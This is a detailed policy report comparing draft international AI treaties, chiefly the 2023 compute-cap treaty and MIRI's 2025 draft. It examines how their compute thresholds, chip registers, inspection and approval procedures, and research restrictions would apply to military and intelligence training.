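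Detection fails below a certain size even for explosions. In February 2026 the US government accused China of having conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and China denied it. The monitoring network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but they were too weak for the organisation to determine their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian research institute that studied the data, could neither confirm nor refute the accusation, and the data did not rule out a small earthquake. NORSAR estimated that an explosion would have had a yield of roughly 3 to 15 tonnes, or possibly several hundred tonnes or more if China had muffled the blast. Inspectors might be able to settle such a dispute, but they have no right to visit until the treaty enters into force.

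That may never happen. The treaty requires ratification by 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors when the negotiations ended, and nine of these ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists them. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Tonga's ratification in 2026 brought the number of parties to 179, but Tonga is not one of the 44.

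Testing has nevertheless become rare. The head of the test-ban organisation told the UN in 2026 that there had been fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. It is hard to judge how much the treaty contributed to this restraint, because the Cold War had ended and the main nuclear powers had already stopped testing or were about to. The restraint also looks less secure since the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. A voluntary halt to large training runs would probably be even more fragile, because each government would be less likely to notice if another broke it.

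The drafters of an AI treaty would face the same choice about entry into force. If the treaty required ratification by every country with a large stock of advanced chips, any one of them could block it, as nine countries have blocked the test ban. If it could take effect without them, it might bind mainly countries that were unable to exceed the limit.

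## What do the published draft treaties say about government and military training?

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would take effect 60 days after any two states had ratified it, so no single government could block it in the way that nine governments have blocked the test ban. Its main obligation, in Article II, is that each state prohibit the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. The MIRI draft of 2025 would ban training above the same limit. Its article on training does not mention armed forces, but the general wording covers them. The two drafts differ more on what a defence ministry could do below the limit and who would have to approve it.

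### The compute-cap treaty of 2023

The phrase "civilian or military" covers intelligence services whether or not they belong to a defence ministry. If the rule named only armed forces, a government could avoid it by moving its training to a civilian agency. Article II would also require states to prohibit human-level AI, superintelligence and "other forms of highly dangerous" systems for civilian and military purposes, regardless of the FLOP used to train them. A military model trained with 10^23 FLOP could therefore break the treaty if it were capable enough, although the text gives no test for deciding that.

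The ban on possession and use might constrain armed forces more than the ban on development. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, forty times the limit, and anyone can download it. A defence ministry that had installed it would have to delete it, because the treaty has no exception for models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and they think it is not feasible to stop people from using the ones with public parameters. An army that kept a copy on a network with no outside connection would be especially hard to catch.

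The treaty would regulate systems trained with between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP instead of banning them. "Any entity" developing or using one, presumably including ministries, would have to show that it followed safeguards such as information security rules and outside audits. But each state would write and enforce the rules itself, so a defence ministry would answer only to its own government. No international agency would exist at the start, though states would promise to negotiate in good faith to create one, and to negotiate a procedure for independent investigators. They would also have to report the size and location of their large concentrations of advanced hardware, with no exception for military sites.

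The text treats civilian and military developers differently in one place, Article VIII. It requires civilian developers to share evidence of dangerous AI development through a special channel, but does not require this of military developers. Their government would have to report the evidence instead, which is unlikely to work when that government is breaking the treaty.

Another problem is that the treaty defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers now train large models mostly in 16-bit and 8-bit formats. Read literally, the definition leaves those operations out. A sensible reader would convert them, but if four 8-bit operations counted as one 32-bit operation, a developer could do four times as many 8-bit operations before reaching the limit. The MIRI draft avoids this by counting either the plain number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

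### How the MIRI draft covers armed forces

Each state's promise in Article IV not to conduct training above the limits covers its armed forces. Under general international law, armed forces are organs of the state, so a training run by the army counts as one by the state. The test-ban treaty works the same way and does not mention armies either.

The commentary confirms that the agreement was meant to apply to militaries and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues discuss how to monitor data centres that belong to them, and list classified data among the sensitive material that inspectors might find in a training dataset.

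General wording would probably hold up against a government that wanted an exemption, because governments that want military exclusions normally write them down. The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention contain explicit exclusions, as does the IAEA's inspection agreement, for uses such as submarine fuel. A treaty without such a clause therefore covers the military by default. But a government might still try to exclude its forces through a reservation, a statement made on joining that changes a treaty's effect for that state. None of the draft's fifteen articles forbids reservations. General treaty law does not allow a reservation that defeats a treaty's object and purpose. An exemption for military training probably would, but other governments would have to make that argument. Adding "civilian or military" to Article IV would make it easier for them to do so, though it might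 also lead defence ministries to read the clause more closely.

Article II defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and provides that any unauthorised development beyond the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A ministry caught training a model with 10^25 FLOP therefore could not defend itself by proving that it wanted the model for supply planning. The article goes further than most purpose-blind rules, which ignore the aim of an activity, by assigning one. This matters because the agreement permits much harsher responses to attempts to build superintelligence than to ordinary breaches of a treaty.

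The draft has three limits on training:

- 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold, above which nobody may train a model.
- 10^23 FLOP, the Strict Post-training Threshold, above which nobody may carry out a post-training run.
- 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, above which a run needs a report, approval and monitoring.

Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training. A defence ministry with a copy of Llama 3.1 405B could therefore keep and adapt it, but using no more than 10^23 FLOP per training run, about 0.25% of the computation Meta used to train it. A fine-tuning job that used 1% of the original computation would be about four times the limit. The limit is meant to prevent large modifications of models already in circulation, since nobody can recall them.

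A ministry could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, the most an owner may keep together without supervision, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years.

### A military run between the limits

Suppose the defence ministry gives up its run of 10^26 FLOP and plans one of 10^23, to train a small model on classified reports. Under Article IV it would go through these steps:

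1. The government reports the run to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's international staff, before it starts. The report includes all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP.
2. The body's staff examine the data under supervision, at the training site or through a secure channel, and the ministry logs what they look at. If the ministry does not give them enough access, they can refuse the run.
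3. American and Chinese inspectors, physically present at the site, check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. Both must approve the run in writing, and either can demand changes. They may not take data or storage devices away.
4. During training, the technical body may monitor the run and ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, including the finished one. It can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour.

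Under Article XIII, the body may also require tests of the finished model, at its own premises or in a monitored data centre. Other states may learn which tests it ran and see a summary of the results, but they do not get the model.

For the armed forces, this procedure could matter more than the ban at 10^24 FLOP. An American military run would need a Chinese official's signature, and vice versa. Article IV does not limit the grounds on which an inspector may refuse, so China could reject every run the Pentagon proposed because the models would be useful in a war. If both governments did this, the effective limit for their armed forces would be 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the Strict Threshold.

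They might not go that far, because each would need approval for its own runs and could trade one approval for another. The draft also allows less intrusive monitoring at sensitive data centres, but that provision covers checks on how chips are used and does not remove the need for both signatures.

A defence laboratory that had secretly found a more efficient training method would have to reveal it to use it above 10^22 FLOP, because the laboratory would need to ask the technical body to add the method to the approved list. Developing the method might also be illegal, because Article VIII restricts research that would greatly reduce the computing power needed for advanced general-purpose AI. Like the article on training, Article VIII binds both states and the entities within their jurisdiction.

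### Who would decide

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs the agreement. It acts by consensus, so both governments must agree before it can set a policy, order an inspection of a suspected site or appoint the Director-General, who runs the technical body. That body does the daily work through several divisions, including ones for tracking chips, checking how owners use them, controlling research and collecting information from national intelligence services. The technical body can propose new limits, but either government may veto its decisions. When delay would be a security risk, the Director-General can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

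So neither superpower would have to accept a lasting change to the rules for its own military against its will, but other countries would have no such protection. If France joined, its defence ministry would need American and Chinese approval for a training run of 10^23 FLOP, and the technical body would pass information about the run to both governments. France would have no vote on American or Chinese runs. It could recommend amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them. The Council's own amendments would take effect as soon as its members agreed, so the United States and China could tighten the limits on French military training without French consent.

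Scher and colleagues argue that a small Council reflects who leads in AI and keeps decisions fast. They accept that the permanent members of the UN Security Council and other strong states will join only if the agreement suits their security interests, and they leave who else gets a seat to negotiation. A country with nuclear weapons and its own AI industry would probably demand one. Each new member would have a veto, so the Council would lose some of the speed that its small size was meant to provide.

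The power to grant exceptions, which the draft calls carve-outs, also favours the Council's members. The technical body may authorise runs above the Strict Threshold for civilian uses such as medical technology and for "other activities deemed safe by the Director-General". The draft does not exclude military activities from that last category, so a military purpose could become a reason for permission. The United States and China could, for example, have larger models for detecting missile launches if both wanted them and the Director-General agreed that they were safe. A third country could get the same exception only if neither the United States nor China objected.

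### Earlier and later versions

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version, is on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same three figures for training and the same two promises, not to conduct and not to permit. Its institutions are quite different, and its agency has a different name, the International Superintelligence Agency.

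| | Website version | MIRI draft of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China, with room to add others |
| Council decisions | Mostly by majority | By consensus |
| Approval of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | By the agency; 30 days without a reply counts as approval, unless the agency asks for more time | In writing, by American and Chinese inspectors on site |
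| Information about declared runs | Stays with the agency unless it finds a violation | Goes to the United States and China |
| Training methods | No approved list | Only methods on the approved list |
| Exceptions | Two-thirds of the council must agree | The technical body decides, subject to either member's veto |

The website version is better for a defence ministry with a medium-sized training run, because it would deal with an international agency that kept the ministry's secrets, and no single rival could stop the run. But a majority of the council could approve an inspection of an American or Chinese military site over that government's objection, which neither superpower seems likely to accept. The later draft removes that risk for both countries but requires each to show its military training to the other.

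MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, keeps the three limits and the approval by both countries' inspectors. It describes the text as a bilateral agreement that other nations would join later, and the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" just the United States and China, which makes a wider Council sound less likely than it did in the 2025 draft. The summary repeats the promise not to conduct or permit training above the limits but does not explicitly say that this includes armed forces, so someone who read only the summary might not realize that it does.

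Scher and colleagues sketch a sequence of stages in which states would take on these duties. The early stages depend much more on the purpose of AI systems than the final agreement does. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for certain ends, such as being the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. Next, they would confidentially tell each other once a year about their most consequential AI systems, including each system's purpose, capabilities and data centre locations. They would also give notice of major training runs. In the third stage, they would negotiate the ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. A defence ministry might find the second stage harder to accept than the ban, because it would have to describe the purpose of its systems to its main rival before either side had accepted any limit.

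### Three proposals with higher limits

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware through international agreements. Four set limits on computing power, and the other four concentrate on verification. The four with limits are the MIRI draft and three proposals from 2025: *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. The comparison's figures for the MIRI draft match the draft's text. The table adds the 2023 treaty, which the comparison does not include.

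| Proposal | Ban on training above | Regulation or monitoring above | Limits on speed or chips | The run of 10^26 FLOP, if covered | Military training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-cap treaty (2023) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | None | Banned | Covered expressly |
| MIRI draft (2025) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | Banned | Covered by general wording |
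| Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | None listed | Banned | Unclear from the limits alone |
| *A Narrow Path* (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 | Needs a licence; must run on a slower cluster | Unclear from the limits alone |
| *Keep the Future Human* (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 | Needs a licence | Unclear from the limits alone |

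The comparison lists what each proposal limits and how inspectors would verify it, but not whose training is limited, so it doesn't show whether the last three proposals cover a defence ministry. The compute thresholds don't show this either, since a law can combine a threshold with a military exclusion, as the EU AI Act does. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control, whoever has it. That would include military chips, since an army with 100,000 of them could violate any limit in the table. However, this is Koopmanschap and Barten's own principle, and their analysis leaves out legal questions and objections based on sovereignty.

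The limits on speed would restrict a ministry even where the limit on total FLOP would not. In the example, the 100,000 chips deliver 10^20 useful FLOP/s and finish the run in 12 days. If the limits apply to a whole cluster, that speed is exactly the limit in *Keep the Future Human* and ten times the limit in *A Narrow Path*. A ministry bound by *A Narrow Path* would have to use a cluster a tenth of the size, and the run would take about four months. To reach the 10^27 FLOP at which the ban begins, the fastest legal cluster would need about three years under *A Narrow Path* and four months under *Keep the Future Human*, so other countries would have more time to notice under *A Narrow Path*.

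Miotti's proposed limit rose a thousandfold, from 10^24 FLOP in the compute-cap treaty to 10^27 in *A Narrow Path*. Yet the treaty's reason for yearly reviews, given in Article III, is that dangerous AI will need less computing power as methods improve, which implies a falling limit. GPT-4 had already passed 10^25 FLOP when the treaty appeared, so a ban at 10^24 would have forced developers to use less computing power than they had already used, while a ban at 10^27 still left them room to grow in 2025.

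### How the limits compare with current training runs

Developers publish few figures, so the proposed limits can only be compared with estimates of the largest training runs of 2026. According to MIRI, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP as of 2025. Grok-3 passed 10^26 early that year. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that the computing power used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half, and the largest runs would have reached 10^27 FLOP sometime in 2026. This estimate may be too high, because developers have shifted some computing power from training models to having them reason as they answer. If it is roughly right, the two most permissive proposals would now begin to stop the largest runs, which would be about a thousand times above the limit of 10^24 FLOP.

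The gap in ability is probably smaller than the gap in computing power. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^24 FLOP because they do not expect models below that size to be dangerous with 2025 methods, and because it leaves a margin for better methods. Some models near the frontier in August 2025 had needed only a few times more. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. A ministry that trained at the limit could therefore expect a useful model, and a better one each year if methods kept improving despite the restrictions on research.

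Armed forces have accepted limits below their existing strength before. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and to the START treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union each had to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. The MIRI draft is less demanding in one respect, since armies could keep every model they already had. The compute-cap treaty is closer to the naval precedent because it would make armies give up models in service. But while a navy could check compliance by counting its rival's battleships from outside, a government that had deleted its models would have no comparable way to check that its rival had done the same.

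## Should the line be drawn on training compute, chips or capability?

The published drafts mainly limit training compute, and some also limit chips or forbid dangerous capabilities. The choice matters a great deal to a defence ministry because each measure requires a different kind of access to its work.

### What inspectors would have to see

Pistillo and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate training compute before a run begins and that an outsider can verify it afterwards. A ministry would declare the size of its planned model and dataset, and the agency would calculate the training compute from those figures.

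To check the declaration, an inspector has to know what the chips were doing. Suppose an air force owns 1,000 H100s. At 10^15 useful FLOP/s each, they could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in under 12 days. They could also simulate airflow over wings all year without breaking any rule. The inspector can't tell these two cases apart by counting chips, so he or she needs evidence of the workload, such as the training code, the operator's logs or measurements of power use and network traffic.

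A limit on chip holdings requires much less access. An inspector can count machines and read serial numbers without learning what they compute. But the limit also covers computers that do no AI work. Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so their draft covers any large enough set that an owner could configure for AI, including every supercomputer. Three servers with eight H100s each qualify if they are in the same building. Scher and colleagues accept that armed forces and intelligence agencies may own such clusters for purposes unrelated to AI and may not want anyone monitoring them. Those purposes probably include codebreaking and weapons simulation.

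A line drawn on capability would track the danger most closely. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. But an agency can test only a model that already exists, and it needs access to that model. A model trained on classified reports might repeat them in its answers, and a good test of its hacking skills would show a rival which attacks the model could carry out. The ministry that owns the model would also have a reason to hand over a weakened copy.

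A capability limit could forbid the models a defence ministry most wants, such as one that lets a military cyber command break into well-defended networks. Under a compute limit, the command could keep that ability if it could get it from a model small enough to train within the limit.

| Measure | When the agency can apply it | What it must see at a military site | What it catches unnecessarily | What it misses |
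|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before, during and after a run | What the chips are doing | Large but harmless models | Dangerous models that need little computation |
| Chip holdings | At any time | The machines and their number | Supercomputers that do no AI | What the chips are computing |
| Capability | Once a model exists | The model and its answers | Little, if the tests are good | Abilities that the tests fail to reveal |

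### Why the MIRI draft relies on compute

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability and use compute only as a measurable stand-in for it. The main reason for using a stand-in, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, is that by the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, it may be too late to contain the model.

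Containment is difficult, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), because the parameters of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and normal training leaves many copies on different machines. Nobody knows how to prove to another state that every copy is gone. If an agency discovered a forbidden capability in a finished military model, it could order the ministry to delete the model but could not confirm the deletion.

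Reliably predicting a model's abilities before training would solve this problem. Companies already use "scaling laws", formulas fitted to small training runs, to predict how well a larger model will predict text. But MIRI notes that nobody can confidently infer from this whether the model will have a practical ability such as conducting AI research. The formulas also assume that training methods and data quality stay the same, and both are improving quickly. MIRI describes its own limit of 10^24 FLOP as a gamble that this is too little compute to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins.

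### How quickly a compute limit goes out of date

Developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of capability, because their algorithms and data improve. If the requirement falls by the same factor every year, the time before a run can match one a hundred times its size is:

**years = log(100) ÷ log(yearly factor)**

Under the MIRI draft, a ministry can use up to 10^22 FLOP for a run without telling anyone. After this length of time, a run of that size would match a 10^24 FLOP run from the start of the agreement, and a run at the Strict Threshold would match the 10^26 FLOP run that the ministry had given up.

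Until recently, the usual estimate was that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell threefold each year. That estimate came from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered models from 2012 to 2023 and looked mainly at pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of roughly two- to sixfold, also from a 2024 study.

Two analyses from December 2025 used newer models. In one, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked for models that matched an earlier level of capability with less computation. They warn that this method can produce absurd results. For example, a fivefold saving within one month becomes an improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million, times over a year.

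In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, a co-author of the MIRI draft, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. For each level of capability, he drew a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least computation. The median of the lines gave 16-fold, and an average using weights he chose himself gave 60-fold. He forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, criticised Scher's reliance on such methods but agreed that threefold was too low.

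Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" because there are few data points, developers often don't disclose how much computation they used, and some models do better on tests than in practice.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Source of the figure | Time for 10^22 FLOP to match today's 10^24 |
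|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Bottom of Ho's range | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | Top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 2.0 years |
| 16-fold | Scher's median | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | Scher's weighted average | 1.1 years |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the original figures would become obsolete well before the end of a halt lasting several decades. But the rates come from a period when developers were free to train ever larger models, so progress under a treaty might be slower.

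One reason is that some improvements pay off mainly in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two such improvements. Developers adopted the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and found a better balance between a model's size and its training data. According to Ho, the study found that a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If most progress works like this, capping the size of runs would also slow the fall in the computation needed to reach a given capability. However, the study extrapolated from experiments below 10^18 FLOP to runs of 10^23, so it is weak evidence about runs near the treaty's limits.

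Small models may also improve partly because developers train them to imitate larger ones, a technique called distillation. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the computation. The MIRI draft allows existing large models to stay in use, so a ministry could keep using them to train small ones. Using a large model to generate training data would apparently not count towards the limit, because the draft defines a training run as computation that optimises a model's parameters. Distillation could bring small models closer to the best existing ones, though it is less clear that it could make them better than those models.

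Limits on chips go out of date in the same way. Scher and colleagues calculate that if the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the cluster size an agency must monitor does too. Their limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about five after one year and to fewer than two after the second. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that an agency could still monitor known chips as the limit fell, but could no longer find all the hidden ones. A capability limit does not have this problem, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous however little computation it took to train.

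### Is compute too poor a proxy?

*The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from the language model developer Cohere, argues that compute does not equal capability and that capability does not equal risk. Better data or more post-training can make a small model stronger than a large one. A model may also solve harder problems if its owner lets it reason for longer, which adds nothing to its training compute. A small model that steers weapons could do more damage than a large one that summarises reports.

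The objection about weapons is correct, but it counts against a compute limit only if the treaty is meant to control weapons, and the MIRI draft is meant to prevent superintelligence. The objections about capability are more serious, and MIRI largely accepts them. Its main defence of a compute limit is that an agency can measure compute in advance and from outside, and that no better measure is available at that stage.

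Longer reasoning may be easier to control than it seems. Barnett suggests that if dangerous amounts of it require a large cluster, that cluster will already be monitored. But the monitors would then have to check how the ministry uses its models, which the MIRI draft mostly avoids.

An agency can also combine the measures by using compute as a filter, as Pistillo and colleagues recommend, and then testing the models selected. The MIRI draft does this for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If models in this range become more capable than expected, the agency learns that its limits are too high. Combining the measures is probably the best answer to the critics, but it is also the most intrusive option for a ministry, which would have to reveal its chips, workload and model. The agency does not test models trained with less than 10^22 FLOP, so it could miss dangerous ones if that limit became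 outdated.

### Restricting research to keep the limits useful

The MIRI draft is meant to slow the decay by restricting the research that causes it. If research controls cut the yearly efficiency gain from a factor of 3 to 1.5, it would be about 11 years, instead of four, before a run of 10^22 FLOP could match today's run of 10^24. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months.

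Article VIII covers research on more efficient training methods, methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A division of the agency would sort this research into controlled work, which may continue under monitoring, and prohibited work. Research on specific applications would stay legal if it does not advance general abilities. The draft's examples are civilian, such as medical diagnosis, but the wording also seems to allow a navy to develop better software for recognising submarines by their sound.

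The restrictions also guard against sudden jumps in efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. An agency that watched only the average trend might have little warning of another such invention.

A secret military laboratory would be the hardest place to enforce these rules, because a few people with ordinary computers can develop an algorithm. The draft proposes interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and American and Chinese auditors stationed in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Barnett thinks other governments might notice if a state recruited the best of them for a secret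 programme. But he warns that states that bar inspectors from military data centres may also bar them from classified research. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, tracking people will achieve much less.

Governments have restricted dangerous research before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear weapon design information secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out. But that law reserved the knowledge for the government's own weapons programme. The MIRI draft would stop the government's scientists too, so the precedent is much less useful for persuading a defence ministry.

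### Who can change the limits

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China can each veto any lasting change to the limits, but the Director-General alone can make urgent changes that last 30 days. These can alter the FLOP thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research.

Suppose the US defence department spent four years preparing a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the Director-General cut the Strict Threshold to 10^23 during the run. The department would probably have to stop, because Article IV does not guarantee that an approved run may finish. But the cut would lapse after 30 days unless the US government agreed to keep it. The United States and China, which each have a veto, therefore risk only an interruption, while a country without one could lose its whole programme.

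A lasting cut in the compute limit would hurt armed forces that obeyed the rules. A limit that falls at the same rate as the computation needed leaves everyone able to train equally capable models only if everyone can use the more efficient methods. Above 10^22 FLOP, the MIRI draft allows only methods on an approved list. If the agency lowered the limit because someone elsewhere had secretly found a better method, a ministry that had followed the rules would have to train smaller models with the old methods.

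The vetoes also make it easy for the limits to become too loose. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling and nobody lowers the limits, the treaty permits more capable models every year. A government whose armed forces benefit from this only has to veto any reduction. It might choose not to, since its rival would benefit as well, but the draft does not require it to decide.

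Drafters could reverse the default by scheduling annual cuts that take effect unless both governments agree to suspend them. Military planners would then know the limits years in advance, but the right rate would be hard to choose. If the schedule assumed that the computation needed for a given capability would fall threefold each year, and it actually fell tenfold, then after two years the limit would be nine times lower while the computation needed would be a hundred times lower. The agency would still need a way to make faster cuts, so planners could not rely fully on the timetable.

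## How would military-held chips be brought into declared facilities?

An agency can enforce limits only on chips it can find. The MIRI draft therefore requires each state to bring its larger sets of AI chips into declared facilities, sites that the state has reported to the agency and opened to its monitoring. Article V, which sets out this duty, has no exception for chips that belong to armed forces or intelligence agencies. Most of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of where chips are, but only the MIRI draft would make owners gather them in monitored sites.

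*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tracking chips is more reliable than searching for suspicious buildings, because secret data centres may be hard to detect and several sites can increasingly share one training run. The paper warns that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so an agency may have to watch fairly small sites too.

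### Which sets of chips count

The duty applies to every covered chip cluster, meaning a set of AI chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if data can pass between their machines at more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner has connected them to work on the same task. Scher and colleagues chose a data rate faster than internet connections outside data centres so that ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. They added the memory limit to make it harder to spread a forbidden training run over many small sites.

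The limit of 16 depends on how long a cluster needs to reach the draft's training thresholds. The times below assume 8-bit arithmetic at half peak speed, which Scher and colleagues consider realistic but optimistic.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When monitoring should begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
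| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Within two years |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

A forbidden run on 16 chips would therefore be slow enough to be somewhat impractical. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 10,000 chips is probably easy to find. They are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect one with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

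The limit of sixteen H100s was also meant to leave hobbyists alone. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own them in such numbers. But $500,000 is a small sum for a defence ministry, so the price does little to keep an army below the limit.

### The inventory and the register

Each state has 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find, list and consolidate all its covered clusters. By then it must also give a register of them to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's international staff. The register lists the chips' locations, types and numbers, how they are connected, and any serial numbers. The state must update it at least every 90 days.

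Scher and Thiergart describe a simple way to check a register, in which inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Remote checks might eventually replace some of these visits, but today's chips are not secure enough for that.

A government can find privately held chips by requiring owners to report them, checking sales records and sending in the police. It does not need to search for its own military chips this way, because the ministry that holds them already knows where they are. A search by domestic authorities would therefore do little to reassure a rival about military clusters, and the rival would have to rely on its own intelligence and on inspectors.

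Before a registered chip can be moved, the state must give at least 14 days' notice and the technical body must approve the transfer. Inspectors may watch the move. For emergency transfers made for safety or security reasons, the state can instead notify the agency as soon as practicable, and the agency then verifies what happened. A ministry could use this clause to move chips out of a base it expected to be attacked, but it might also use the clause to hide chips, so inspectors would probably treat any emergency transfer with suspicion.

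Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction. The owner may not destroy them unsupervised or salvage parts without permission. Otherwise a state could report 1,000 chips as scrapped and install them elsewhere.

Article V also requires declared facilities to be accessible. For example, inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. A warship carrying a covered cluster could have trouble meeting this requirement, and Article V has no special rule for clusters that move. A navy would probably have to limit each ship to 16 H100-equivalents or negotiate an exception.

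### Who keeps the chips, and where

Owners keep their chips and may continue to use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. Chips at sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can usually stay there if the agency can secure and monitor the site. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips into a larger monitored facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too burdensome, because cloud customers already work this way.

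Moving chips to a declared facility could be much more onerous for an intelligence agency. An agency with 200 H100s in its own building would have to send classified data over a network to a site that foreign inspectors visit. Encrypting the connection could reduce the risk, but the chips at the site would still have to process the data. The draft also forbids splitting the cluster into sets of 16 or fewer chips to escape the duty. The agency could, however, share a monitored site with other secret users instead of commercial ones, since Article V does not require military and civilian chips to be in the same building.

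### The deadlines do not match

Article V gives states 120 days to complete the process, but Appendix D, which describes how to carry it out, allows two years. The appendix starts with the largest clusters because they can break the limits fastest and are easiest to find. Monitoring begins on day 1 for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 for those above 1,000 and by day 100 for those above 100. Authorities then spend up to two years tracking down clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents.

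The two timetables are roughly similar on reporting, since under the appendix's timetable owners should also have reported every covered cluster to their government by day 100. They differ on consolidation, because in the appendix authorities are still moving clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents at day 100. Scher and colleagues accept that states may need to build more data-centre space to house these clusters.

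Suppose the US Air Force discovers in month 14 that one of its research offices has 40 unreported H100s. According to the appendix, authorities should be finding clusters of this size at about that point, but under Article V the United States would already have been in breach for ten months. The Chinese government would have no easy way to tell an oversight from concealment, and it could use the discovery as grounds for an accusation.

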